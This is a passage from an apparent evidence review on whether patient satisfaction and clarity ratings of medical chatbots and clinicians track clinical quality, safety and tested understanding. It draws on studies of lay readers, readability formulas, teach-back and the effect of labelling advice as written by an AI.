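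A study of this size could have missed a weak link. With 236 patients, a correlation of 0.18 would reach significance about 80% of the time, but a correlation of 0.11 only about 40%. *Relationship Between Clinical Quality and Patient Experience* found correlations of roughly that size between survey scores and clinical quality scores for 7,759 general practices in England. The highest was 0.18, which means patients' scores accounted for about 3% of the variation in clinical quality. More than half were 0.11 or less. Most were statistically significant, but with so many practices even a correlation of 0.03 would be.

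Patient ratings can even be slightly lower where technical quality is higher. *Comparison of Perceived and Technical Healthcare Quality in Primary Health Facilities* reports that in Ghanaian clinics, technical quality had a correlation of −0.10 with clients' ratings and 0.46 with staff ratings. Staff presumably see more of what happens out of the patient's sight.

Patients may be better at judging the parts of care they take part in. *Patient-reported experience and quality of care for people with schizophrenia* compared patients' satisfaction ratings with audit results. Satisfaction correlated significantly with care planning (0.27), but not with overall quality, physical health monitoring or drug treatment. The researchers tested several correlations, so this one could be due to chance. It is plausible, though, because patients are likely to know whether anyone has made a plan with them,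 and much less likely to know which blood tests they should have had.

### Harm and safety

Reviews of many studies have found more support for patient ratings. *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience* (2013), by Doyle, Lennox and Bell, covered 55 studies and found that patient experience was consistently and positively associated with safety and clinical effectiveness. The outcomes ranged from mortality and length of stay to whether patients took their medicines or went for screening. Some of these outcomes depend on the patient's cooperation, which may increase when a doctor listens and explains well. Doyle and colleagues reported only "some evidence" of a positive association for technical quality and adverse events, the outcomes closest to a chatbot's mistakes.

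A newer review, *Evidence on the links between patient experience and safety* (King, Ainley and colleagues, 2026), focused on safety and found more mixed results. It covered 30 studies, all from hospitals and other secondary care. Seven found that better experience consistently went with better safety, six found no association, and 17 found an association on some measures but not on others. No study found that patients had a worse experience where care was safer, which suggests that hospitals need not choose between the two. But none of the studies was a randomized trial, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. They disclose that they work for a charity that runs patient surveys.

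Twelve of these studies compared patients' ratings with how people, mostly staff, perceived the hospital's safety culture, and did not measure harm. Of the 18 that looked at incidents such as falls and complications, three found a consistent association, 11 had mixed results and four found none.

King and colleagues suggest that specific questions, for example about communication, might detect safety problems better than a single overall rating. Their counts fit this idea, but could also reflect how many comparisons each study made. Of the 16 studies that used only an overall measure, six found no association with safety, while all 14 studies that asked about specific aspects of care found at least one. A study that makes more comparisons has more chances of finding an association. Even if there were no real link, ten independent comparisons at the 5% level would produce at least one significant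 result about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95^10).

In one of the reviewed studies, patients' answers about getting help and having their pain controlled correlated with the hospital's safety indicators, but their answers about explanations of medicines and discharge information did not. The last two topics are the closest to how clear patients find a chatbot, so this study gives little reason to expect that a chatbot rated as clear is also safe.

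Some of the agreement between ratings and safety arises because harm makes a patient's experience worse. A patient who falls on the ward knows about it and may rate the hospital lower, but ratings can reflect harm in this way only if the patient notices that something went wrong. PSNet's *The Association Between Complications, Incidents, and Patient Experience* summarizes a study by de Vos and colleagues that separated patients who reported problems with their care from those who did not. Among patients who reported no problems, those who had suffered a complication or safety event were less likely to describe their experience as neutral or negative than those who had not, perhaps because staff gave them more attention afterwards. Harm that these patients hadn't connected with their care did not lower their ratings.

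### Do satisfied patients die sooner?

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used a national survey in which 51,946 American adults rated their doctors and other clinicians, and tracked deaths among 36,428 of them for an average of 3.9 years. Compared with the least satisfied quarter, the most satisfied quarter had 8.8% higher health spending in the following year and a 26% higher risk of death (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%). These figures are adjusted for age, income, insurance, illness and earlier use of care.

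The satisfaction score is relevant to chatbots because its questions closely resemble those in AI studies. In four of its five items, patients reported how often clinicians listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect for what the patient had to say and spent enough time. The fifth was an overall rating.

Fenton and colleagues thought overtreatment might be responsible. Patients ask for tests and drugs they don't need, doctors who agree get better ratings, and the unnecessary treatment sometimes does harm. The data cannot show that this happened, because nobody recorded what patients asked for or whether their treatment was necessary.

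In *Satisfied to Death* (2012), a letter to the same journal, Friedberg, Safran and Schneider offered several methodological reasons why people with better experience scores might also have more hospital stays, higher costs and more deaths. Illness could be a confounder, since very sick people rely heavily on their doctors, are grateful to them and are also more likely to die. Fenton's team had tried to test this by leaving out patients who rated their health as poor and had at least three chronic diseases. The excess risk of death rose to 44%, whereas it would be expected to fall if illness explained the link.

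Most of the same team returned to the question with more data. Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues (2019), in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample*, followed 92,952 people for two years each, during which 907 died. They adjusted for more characteristics in each successive analysis:

| Adjusted for | Odds of death, most satisfied quarter against least | 95% interval |
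|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, income and other social factors | 0.91 | 0.73–1.14 |
| The same, plus self-reported health | 1.57 | 1.25–1.98 |
| The same, plus smoking, chronic diseases and use of care | 1.59 | 1.26–2.02 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, so the link between satisfaction and death appears only when the analysis compares people who describe their health in the same way. The link was significant only in women.

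This pattern could arise without any bad care, because some people rate everything generously. Imagine two women who both call their health "good". One is a generous rater who is rather ill and gives her doctor full marks, while the other is a harsh rater who is quite well and gives her doctor middling marks. After the adjustment, they count as equally healthy, but the more satisfied woman is more likely to die. Leaving out people who rate their health as poor wouldn't solve this, because generous raters who are ill would remain. Generous rating does not explain why only women showed the link, though, and the survey data alone cannot confirm that it caused the pattern. Jerant and colleagues point to characteristics of the more satisfied women as a possible source of the higher risk.

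Both studies count against the assumption that high marks for listening, respect and explanation mean patients are getting care that keeps them alive. Neither is good evidence that respectful doctors endanger their patients.

Patient satisfaction can be linked to higher or lower spending, depending on whether researchers compare patients or hospitals. In the 2012 study, more satisfied patients cost more. But research cited in *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* found that Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, paid $2,698 less on average for major surgery at hospitals with higher satisfaction scores. Both can be true if, for example, patients at a well-run hospital rate it 9 and 10 and cost $10,000 and $12,000, while patients at a badly run one rate it 7 and 8 and cost $15,000 and $17,000. Within each hospital the happier patient costs more,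 but the hospital with happier patients costs less. A hospital's good average may therefore reflect good management without implying that its most satisfied patients received the best care.

### Two judges of one consultation

*Rating Communication in GP Consultations* (Burt, Abel and colleagues, 2016) used films of patients with their family doctors in England, which show the conversation more directly than records or death certificates do. Straight after the consultation, patients rated the doctor on seven aspects of communication, including listening, explaining and taking problems seriously. Four doctors with experience of teaching communication then scored 56 of the films against a professional standard.

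Patients' scores and trained raters' scores had a correlation of 0.29, just short of statistical significance. Patients nearly always rated a consultation highly when the raters did, but their scores ranged from poor to very good when the raters rated it poorly. Of the 19 patients whose consultations were in the raters' lowest-scoring third, eight gave at least 75 out of 100. The most common score from patients was 100, while the raters' average scores never exceeded 6.8 out of 10.

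Patients in this study judged communication they had experienced themselves, so one might expect them to agree with the trained raters more closely than they would on technical quality. The trained raters may be wrong, because they applied a professional standard and could not know how the conversation felt. Burt and colleagues still think the most likely explanation for the disagreement is that some patients recognize poor communication but hesitate to give it a low score.

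The study deliberately included many consultations with low patient ratings, which are rare in practice. Nationally, 94% of patients rate every aspect of the doctor's communication as good or very good. By a rough calculation, a clinic that relies on complaints could miss most poor consultations. In the study, 11 of the 18 consultations that patients scored low (61%) and eight of the 38 they scored high (21%) were in the lowest third of the raters' scores. If the same shares applied to 100 ordinary consultations, about four of the six with low patient scores and about 20 of the 94 with high scores would be poor by the raters' standard, so the low scores would identify only about four of the 24 poor consultations.

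Averages do better. Suppose each patient's rating has a correlation *r* with the doctor's real skill, and the rest of the rating is random noise that differs from patient to patient. The average of *n* ratings then has this correlation with skill:

correlation of the average = *r* / √(*r*² + (1 − *r*²)/*n*)

If a single rating correlates with skill at *r* = 0.29, the average of 30 ratings correlates with it at 0.86, and the average of 100 at 0.95. Burt and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a simulation. They recommend using patients' scores to rank doctors, but not to judge that a high-scoring doctor communicates well in absolute terms.

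But if patients cannot perceive a certain kind of error in a chatbot's advice at all, *r* is 0, and the formula gives 0 however many ratings the hospital collects, because more ratings reduce noise but don't help patients perceive the error.

### Lay readers and AI advice

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested whether people without medical training can spot errors in an AI's advice. They took 150 questions posted on HealthTap, an American online health service, along with its doctors' replies. They had GPT-3, a language model now several generations old, answer the same questions. Four physicians classed 56% of the AI answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy.

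In the main experiment, 96 people recruited online each read ten questions with an answer, chosen at random from 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy ones. Nobody told them who had written the answers. They imagined that they were the patient and gave these ratings, on a five-point scale except for validity:

| Lay readers' judgement | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy | Doctors |
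|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the answer | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |
| Called the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Found it trustworthy | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Found it complete and satisfactory | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Readers gave the low-accuracy answers slightly lower scores than the high-accuracy ones, so their ratings were not quite blind to errors. Bayes' rule shows how little a good rating is worth:

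odds of a low-accuracy answer after a good rating = odds before × (share of low-accuracy answers rated good / share of high-accuracy answers rated good)

Before any rating, the odds that an answer is a low-accuracy one are 44 to 56. The likelihood ratio for a "valid" rating is 0.87/0.95, or about 0.92. A "valid" rating therefore lowers the chance that the answer is a low-accuracy one only from 44% to 42%, while an "invalid" rating raises it to about 67%. Complaints are far more informative than praise here, much as in the English consultations.

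Ratings of clarity followed accuracy even less closely. In a separate experiment with 98 people, readers rated their understanding of low-accuracy AI answers at 4.56 and of high-accuracy AI answers at 4.53. They found both kinds easier to understand than the doctors' answers, some of which were hurried and full of typing errors.

The study's title overstates its findings, because some of the "low accuracy" answers may have been reasonable. An answer was classed as low accuracy if three of the four physicians said "maybe" and the other said "yes". The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. When Shekar and colleagues later asked other physicians to rate answers from AI and doctors without naming the source, the two scored about the same for accuracy, whereas physicians who knew the source rated the AI's answers lower. The readers were mostly under 50 and had no personal stake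 in the answers. A worried patient might read more carefully or be more eager to believe good news.

Current models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3, but that does not make ratings a better way to find the remaining ones. Suppose only 2% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and readers reject wrong and right answers at the same rates as in the experiment, 13% and 5%. Among 1,000 answers, they would reject two or three of the 20 wrong ones and 49 of the 980 right ones. Only about one in 20 of the rejected answers would be wrong, so a hospital would learn less from complaints as its chatbot became more accurate. The visit-preparation trial, which used a much newer model, also found no significant correlation between patients' and doctors' ratings.

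### What a patient is able to notice

In one HealthTap question, a person with air trapped under the skin asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix it. The doctor said no, explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung and described the drainage tube that treats it. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". The AI's reply is grammatical, polite and suitably cautious. Readers would need to know what causes the condition to see that the doctor's answer is better, and someone asking this question probably wouldn't know this.

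An omission is even harder to notice. A second woman could have the same conversation as Mrs Marsh, word for word, but take no blood thinner. The same omission would be dangerous for Mrs Marsh and harmless for the second woman. Unless Mrs Marsh already knows that blood thinners matter after a fall, nothing in the conversation could lead her to rate it lower. Good ratings are then equally likely with and without the error, so the ratio in Bayes' rule is 1 and a good rating does not change the odds of an error.

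Patients may also fail to notice a missed diagnosis, because they don't know what is wrong with them and so can't check the chatbot's suggestion. They may find out weeks later, but most surveys reach them within minutes. A person who doesn't know the answer may hesitate or contradict himself, which warns the listener, but a language model can give a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one.

Patients are much better placed to catch errors about their own lives. They know which operations they have had, what they said two minutes earlier and whether a summary of their symptoms is right, so they are the reference standard for these facts, or close to it. Even then, an overall rating may not show that something went wrong. At least one patient gave ED GOAL-AI the top mark for respect after a technical fault had ended the conversation. Asking patients whether the AI got anything about them wrong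 would probably reveal more than asking how satisfied they were.

The case for patient ratings is strongest for things only the patient can know. UCLA slides on patient surveys describe patients as the best source of information on communication, courtesy and respect, and treat their answers as a complement to measures of technical quality. On this view, the weak correlations do not count against patient ratings, because a hospital would have no need to survey patients if their ratings agreed perfectly with the medical records.

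Respect may also affect accuracy indirectly. King and colleagues note that respectful communication can encourage patients to speak up, which reduces risk. A patient who feels at ease might mention her blood thinner without being asked, while a patient who can be overheard might understate how much she drinks. Low ratings for respect or privacy are therefore a reason to doubt the history the software has collected, even if every question was medically appropriate. High ratings don't show that the history is reliable, because a comfortable patient may still not know which facts the doctor needs.

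Better design could make some omissions visible to patients. If the tablet had ended by showing Mrs Marsh a summary with the line "Medicines: not discussed", she could have filled the gap knowing only the names on her pill boxes.

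## Whether patients who call an explanation clear have understood it

Patients often don't notice what a chatbot has left out, and many don't notice what they have misunderstood. Studies of AI explanations can miss this because researchers use "clarity" for three things. Readability is usually calculated from the length of a text's words and sentences. Felt clarity is the patient's own judgement. For example, *Application of artificial intelligence as postoperative support for patients undergoing thoracic surgery* counted an answer as clear if the patient gave 4 or 5 out of 5 to "Was the answer clear and easy to understand?" Tested understanding is what the patient can correctly restate or do afterwards. Mrs Marsh heard short sentences and called them perfectly clear, but took away only half the advice.

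### Readability formulas

The best-known readability measure is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which a team working for the US Navy derived in the 1970s for training manuals. It estimates the American school grade a reader needs to have reached:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

Here are two versions of the same discharge instruction, each a single sentence:

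| Version | Words | Syllables | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Return to the emergency department immediately if you experience repeated vomiting, increasing drowsiness or a worsening headache." | 17 | 41 | 19.5 |
| "Come back at once if you keep throwing up, get more and more sleepy, or your headache gets worse." | 19 | 22 | 5.5 |

For the first version, the sum is 6.63 + 28.46 − 15.59 = 19.5. That grade implies years of postgraduate study, which is far too high for a sentence that most adults can follow. The formula works better on longer passages, and it gives a higher grade to text containing "emergency department" because the phrase has seven syllables, although nearly everyone knows it.

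The grade does not measure whether the content is correct. If a chatbot wrote "Do not come back" instead of "Come back at once", the text would still score 5.5, because both phrases have four one-syllable words. Leaving out the warning about sleepiness would improve the grade to 3.4. The formula also counts short words as easy even when they are unfamiliar, so "gait" scores the same as "walk".

*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system for simplifying text and reports only a limited correlation between the change in a text's Flesch-Kincaid score and people's ratings of how easy it was to understand.

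Some researchers also use a checklist, the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT), which scores a document as a percentage based on 19 factors. According to NYU Langone's *Artificial intelligence model makes doctors notes more patient friendly*, GPT-4 lowered the reading level of 50 discharge notes from 11th to 6th grade in an early study and raised their PEMAT score from 13% to 81%. The checklist covers more than the reading-level formula does, but it still assesses only the document, not anyone who has read it.

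A simplified text also has to be correct. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies. Simplification lowered the reading level by five or six grades, and lay readers rated the simplified reports 4.04 out of 5 on average for how understandable they were, compared with 2.16 for the originals. But the overall error rate was 7.2%, and the rate of clinically significant errors was 0.9%, although the second figure comes from only two studies. At that rate, a hospital that simplified 10,000 reports would send out about 90 with a clinically significant error, and checking the reading level would not identify them.

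### What emergency patients understand when they leave

Engel, Heisler and colleagues (2009), in *Patient Comprehension of Emergency Department Care and Instructions*, interviewed 140 patients or their caregivers after they left an emergency department. The patients rated their understanding of the diagnosis, the care they had received, what to do next and when to come back. The researchers then compared what patients could recall with the medical record. They found that 78% of patients had gaps in at least one of these four areas and 51% had gaps in two or more.

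Most patients were unaware of the gaps in their understanding. They reported difficulty only 20% of the time when their understanding was deficient, so staff who only asked whether everything was clear would miss about four gaps in five.

According to Medical Xpress (2008), 34% of the gaps in patients' understanding concerned what to do after leaving, 22% the symptoms that should bring them back, and only 15% the diagnosis.

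Two researchers graded each answer on five levels, using a strict standard that counted anything short of complete agreement with the record as a gap, even "near" agreement. Some patients may also have been unable to recall a point because nobody had told them about it. That would be a failure of explanation rather than understanding, though it is just as dangerous for the patient.

*Patients' comprehension of their emergency department encounter*, for which physicians observed the visits, also found that 65.9% of patients had less than good understanding in at least one area. *Older patients' understanding of emergency department discharge information* (Hastings, Barrett and Weinberger, 2011) found that most older patients did not know how their illness was likely to develop or when to return. Hospital staff had given these patients their explanations, so a chatbot that leaves gaps in understanding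 is not necessarily worse than usual care.

### Teach-back

In teach-back, the clinician asks patients to explain the advice in their own words instead of asking "Is that clear?" A nurse might ask Mrs Marsh what would make her come back tonight. If she leaves something out, the nurse explains it differently and asks again.

To score the answers, researchers list the key points in advance. Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients' Medical Comprehension*, used a similar method for written answers. They gave 0 for a point the reader did not mention, 1 for a partial answer and 2 for a full one. Mrs Marsh might score as follows:

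| Key point | Her answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms usually fade within about two weeks | "It'll wear off in a while" | 1 |
| Get help at once for repeated vomiting | "If I keep being sick, I come straight back" | 2 |
| Get help at once for increasing drowsiness | "I'll go home and sleep it off" | 0 |
| Get help at once if the headache gets worse | "If it still hurts, I'll ring my own doctor" | 1 |

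Her total is 4 out of 8. Totals can mislead, because a patient who forgets only the two weeks and one who forgets only the drowsiness both score 6, though the second is in much more danger, so it is better to report the warnings separately.

A study that uses teach-back to measure understanding should score the patient's first attempt, since almost everyone should get full marks once the nurse has corrected them. Teach-back also helps patients learn. *ED-Explain* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which it improved emergency patients' retention of their instructions, and a review that linked it to fewer readmissions within 30 days. Using teach-back in only one arm of a trial would therefore give that arm an unfair advantage on any later outcome.

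### AI explanations that nobody tested on readers

Much of the research on AI discharge information reports only ratings. ED-Explain turns the record of an emergency visit and the original instructions into a video presented by a virtual health worker. Emergency physicians compared 39 videos with the original instructions and rated the videos more accessible to patients (3.4 out of 5, compared with 2.9). They knew which version came from the AI, and no patient watched the videos. In the most serious failure, the AI misrepresented a complex course of treatment.

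In *Enhancing patient participation in emergency department through patient-friendly clinical notes* (2026), a Korean study, 20 patients and 10 clinicians gave AI-written notes an average PEMAT score of 87.2%. Patients who used the notes in simulated consultations reported taking a more active part than in their earlier emergency visits. But it is easier to take part in a simulation than in a real emergency, with or without a note.

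*Patient-Representing Population's Perceptions of GPT-Generated Versus Standard Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2024) surveyed 156 paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each imagined being the patient in one of five invented emergency visits and rated either GPT-4's instructions or standard ones, without knowing which they had. Of those given GPT-4's instructions, 86% agreed that the section on when to return was easy to understand, compared with 77% of those given the standard ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

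Only one of the survey's 33 comparisons was statistically significant. Readers thought GPT-4 did better at explaining the significance of the return warnings (*p* = .01). With 33 independent comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one p-value this low about 28% of the time. The workers took a short quiz on the invented visit, but not on the instructions. The researchers excluded the 31 people who failed it, which is normal quality control but also removes people who may have trouble reading medical text.

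Real emergency patients were less impressed by AI wording in *Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording* (Samardzic, Curkovic and colleagues, 2025). At a Croatian emergency eye unit, 129 patients rated two explanations of their visit, one by a clinician and one by GPT-5, without knowing who had written which. Clarity ratings for the two did not differ significantly. The researchers put both texts into the same template, with headings and bullet points where needed, so the clinician's text may have been easier to follow than the notes patients usually get.

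*Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations* (Seo, Yook and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which 1,000 adults with insomnia symptoms or a smoking habit read about a treatment app. Readers' average rating of how well they understood the insomnia app rose from 1.29 to 1.61 on a scale from 0 to 4 with the AI-simplified text, and from 1.34 to 1.38 with the manufacturer's text. Even the higher rating was below the middle of the scale. Layout may also have affected the results, because the simplified text had clearer paragraphs and emphasized the main points, while the original was plain text. Seo and colleagues say that they did not test anyone's knowledge.

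### What happens when researchers add a test

*Improving Provision of Preanesthetic Information Through Use of the Digital Conversational Agent* (Ferré, Boeschlin and colleagues, 2020) reports both ratings and test results from a study of MyAnesth, which offered French orthopaedic patients videos and 11 question-and-answer pages before they saw an anaesthetist. Of the 98 users, 80 (82%) found the information clear and appropriate, but 65 (66%) opened none of the question pages. Since only 33 opened any, at least 47 of the 80 gave that rating without seeing one. They were presumably rating the videos, which were much more popular.

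The test had nine multiple-choice questions on what experts considered the minimum a patient should know. MyAnesth users' average score rose from 4.3 to 6.1, while the average for patients who had only the appointment rose from 4.2 to 5.2. The tool probably helped, but its users still missed about a third of the questions. The two groups came to the hospital in different months and were not randomized, and the analysis covers only 303 of the 600 tests the team handed out.

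Five newer studies compare original documents with AI-simplified versions. In *A Cross-Sectional Study of GPT4-Based Plain Language Translation of Clinical Notes*, Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2025) recruited 553 patients at Duke University's health system to read discharge notes from a standard set. In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, Stephan, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) gave 576 people one of five types of hospital document. In *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026) paid 803 online workers to read a brain scan report. Guidroz and colleagues randomized 4,563 people to read texts on subjects ranging from biomedical research to law. These four teams tested understanding with multiple-choice questions or a quiz. Holderried and colleagues had 48 people trained to play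 patients read both versions of a discharge letter and answer questions in their own words.

| Study | Felt clarity, original → simplified | Tested understanding, original → simplified |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 12.6 → 14.9 out of 16 | 1.9 → 3.1 out of 4 |
| Stephan and colleagues | Higher for all five document types | 62% → 82% correct |
| Guidroz and colleagues | Ease up by 0.33 on a five-point scale | 44% → 48% correct |
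| Alarifi and colleagues | No rating | 5.61 → 5.78 out of 7 |
| Holderried and colleagues | No rating | 38.5% → 45.7% of key points fully stated |

Simplification improved test results in all five studies, and readers' ratings of clarity rose in the three that measured them. The two tend to improve together on average, but not by the same amount. In Kumar and colleagues' study, readers of the original notes rated their own understanding at 79% of the maximum score but answered fewer than half the questions correctly. A hospital that relied on those ratings would have seen little wrong with its notes and underestimated how much the AI improved them.

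Guidroz and colleagues found that confidence rose significantly in most subject areas, but the gain in correct answers was large only for biomedical articles (14.6 percentage points). They conclude that confidence is not a good proxy for comprehension.

Multiple-choice results also make readers look better informed than they are. Each of Guidroz and colleagues' questions had five options, so someone who guessed every time would get about 20% right. The usual correction, with *k* options, is:

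share known = (share correct − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

This reduces 44.3% to about 30% and 48.2% to about 35%. Paid online readers may not try very hard, so motivated patients could do better.

The pathology report in Stephan and colleagues' study comes closest to a case where ratings rose but understanding did not. Readers found the simplified version much more comprehensible, but the increase in correct answers, from 51.3% to 61.2%, was not significant. A rough 95% interval for the gain runs from −1 to 21 points, so a real improvement is quite possible. Readers of the simplified version still got 39% of the answers wrong. Correct answers rose more for the discharge summary, from 61.8% to 88.7%.

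Restating advice is harder than recognizing the right option. In a study by Holderried and colleagues, readers could look back at the letter while they answered, yet they still missed 24.3% of the key points in the simplified version and 34.8% in the original. Simplification helped most with information about medicines and much less with advice on preventing complications, where readers of the simplified letter missed 37% of the points.

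GPT-4 had also dropped five of the 72 key points from the simplified letters, and the main analysis excluded these points for both versions. Counting them as missed would raise the share of points missed with the simplified letters to about 30%. If readers of the originals missed those five points as often as the others, including them would halve the simplified letters' advantage. Holderried and colleagues report that including all 72 points did not change the overall pattern.

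Patients who understand more may not feel better. In Alarifi and colleagues' trial, simplifying the report did not reduce anxiety, and people who understood it better tended to be slightly more anxious (a correlation of 0.18). Patients could therefore rate an explanation that conveys a serious warning lower than one that falsely reassures them.

Participants in these five studies read standard documents, not their own. *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Hasani, Richter and colleagues, 2025) describes two planned randomized trials that should come closer to real care. Neurosurgery patients will receive a plain-language version of key medical documents, checked by medical staff, before they talk to the doctor.

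### Clear questions and clear explanations

Agents that take histories or ask about values explain little. ED GOAL-AI is not meant to give medical information, so patients who rated its clarity were mainly rating its questions. If a hospital used the same agent to give discharge advice, that rating would be no evidence that patients understood the advice.

Patients can also answer a clear question wrongly. A patient who knows her blood thinner only as her heart tablet may say no when asked, "Do you take a blood thinner?" In *Patients Understanding of their Diagnosis and Treatment Plans During Discharge*, about half of the emergency patients said they understood their condition, but only 7% could name their medicines. Researchers can check for this by comparing patients' answers with their prescriptions, or by asking a few patients what they think the question means.

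### Language, health literacy and hearing

People who are likely to misunderstand an explanation are often missing from these studies. Engel and colleagues interviewed only English speakers, and Samardzic and colleagues excluded patients who read Croatian poorly or could not see well enough to read. In Alarifi and colleagues' trial, 82% of readers had a university degree. This may be why they did well even with the original report, which left little room for improvement.

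Simplification may help most where literacy is low. Kumar and colleagues found larger gains among groups with historically low health literacy. In their preliminary analysis, after adjustment for other factors related to health literacy, Black patients scored 0.63 points lower than white patients on the four-point test with the original notes and 0.22 points lower with the simplified ones. But everyone in the study could read English, and the team recruited them through the hospital's online portal, so the study left out people who struggle to read English or use the portal.

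Lowering the grade level of written material does not help patients who cannot read the language. *Patients Understanding of their Diagnosis and Treatment Plans During Discharge* describes a hospital where all written material for patients was in English, but only 30% of the patients could read English sentences. The others needed a translation or a spoken explanation.

Hearing loss can keep patients from understanding a spoken explanation. MyAnesth had subtitles on its videos and a synthetic voice for its written text, which should help people with some hearing or sight loss. But Ferré and colleagues excluded patients whose deafness or blindness would have stopped them understanding the information, so the 82% who called it clear do not include them. Hearing loss is also a problem for voice agents for older patients, such as ED GOAL-AI. A patient who hears "fifty" when the voice says "fifteen"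 may honestly call the instruction clear, and the mistake would be discovered only if someone asked her to repeat the number.

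## Experiments that change ratings without changing the care

Patients' ratings can rise or fall even when their care stays the same. Researchers measure this by giving everyone the same advice and randomly varying something around it, such as the name of its author. They can vary the survey question instead. If the ratings then differ by more than chance would explain, the care cannot be the reason.

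### The same advice under another name

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, ran two experiments with 2,280 people recruited online. Participants read four exchanges on a health platform, in which patients asked about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, acid reflux and agoraphobia and got answers. Everyone read the same answers, but a third believed that a doctor had written them, a third that an AI chatbot had, and a third that a doctor had worked with an AI. Only the last group was right, because ChatGPT had drafted the answers and a physician had edited and checked them.

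Reis and colleagues report the effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. In the first experiment, people who believed a doctor had written the advice rated it more reliable (*d* = 0.28) and more empathetic (*d* = 0.27) than people who believed an AI had. Both effects are small. With a *d* of 0.28, a randomly chosen person from the "doctor" group gives a higher rating than one from the "AI" group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference.

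The second experiment, with a sample representative of the British population, gave similar results. People were also less willing to follow the advice if they thought AI had been involved (*d* of at least 0.31). In the first experiment, advice from "a doctor and an AI" scored no better than advice from an AI alone, so a hospital that tells patients a doctor checks every message may get less credit for it than it expects.

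The label had no detectable effect on ratings of how easy the advice was to understand. This suggests that who patients think is talking to them affects perceived clarity less than perceived empathy, although the second experiment does not rule out an effect on clarity of up to about 0.2 standard deviations.

The label effect is clearly a bias in ratings of reliability, because identical advice is equally reliable under any label. It is less clearly a bias in ratings of empathy. A patient may feel less cared for because she knows that no person has thought about her, and that feeling is a real part of her experience. A hospital can't discount that feeling, since its patients will know they are talking to software.

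All these participants imagined being someone else, and real patients may react differently. In the trial at the French insurer Alan, where patients wrote in with their own problems, the offer of a clearly labelled AI made almost no difference to trust or to feeling heard, though few patients gave ratings. Even in Reis and colleagues' second experiment, the label didn't affect whether people saved a link to the platform. When they thought doctors wrote the answers, 19.3% saved it, compared with 18.5% when they thought an AI did. Saving a link takes much less trust than following medical advice, but the result suggests that people can rate AI lower and still want to try it.

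Later experiments extended the finding to doctors who use AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,276 adults judged a fictional physician. When the description mentioned AI, even for administrative work only, the average empathy rating fell from 4.00 to 3.80 and willingness to make an appointment from 3.61 to 3.32. This seems to conflict with the PreA trial in China, where patients who had used a chatbot before their appointment rated the doctor as more attentive. But those patients had met the doctor, and the consultation may have affected their ratings more than any general view of AI.

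*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026), a preregistered survey experiment, compared advice from a licensed nurse with the same kind of advice from AI. People found the nurse more credible, but whether the advice matched their expectations mattered more than the source, particularly when the risk was high. This is a problem for anyone using ratings to judge medical advice, because some correct advice is surprising. If the tablet had told Mrs Marsh to have a brain scan although she felt fairly well, she might have found that less credible than being told to rest.

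### When raters don't know that the author is an AI

In many favourable studies of medical chatbots, the raters did not know which answers came from the AI. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, tested the effect of who wrote a message separately from the effect of who the recipient believed had written it. AI messages made people feel more heard than human messages did, but people felt less heard once they realized a message came from an AI. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025), which reviews the experiment, the two effects cancelled out, so when recipients knew the true author, they felt equally heard by the AI and by humans.

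The comparison a hospital needs therefore has two parts:

difference patients report = effect of the words + effect of knowing who wrote them

When raters don't know whether a chatbot was involved, their ratings measure only the effect of the words. In the Shenzhen reception trial, for example, a panel of such raters gave the chatbot arm a higher empathy score. That score can help a developer improve the wording, but it overstates how much more empathetic the chatbot would seem to patients who know what it is, if they react as Yin and colleagues' participants did.

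In an open comparison, patients know whether they are rating a doctor or an AI, so their ratings can reflect that label as well as the quality of the conversation. In the ED GOAL-AI pilot, which was open, patients rated their doctors 0.24 points above the agent for making them feel heard. If we assume, for illustration, a plausible standard deviation of 0.8 points, a label effect as large as the one on empathy in Reis and colleagues' first experiment would be about 0.2 points. That is nearly the whole gap, so the agent may have handled the conversation about as well as the doctors did.

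Hiding the author does not stop raters from guessing. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (2025), licensed mental health clinicians rated psychological advice without being told who had written it. They guessed the author correctly about as often as chance, yet gave better ratings to advice they believed an expert had written. They may have favoured experts, or assumed that the better answers came from experts. Guesses at chance level bias a comparison little, because they affect the AI's and the expert's ratings equally. They bias it more when the style reveals which answers are the AI's, as it probably did at the reception desk. Researchers should therefore ask raters to guess the author and report how often the guesses were right.

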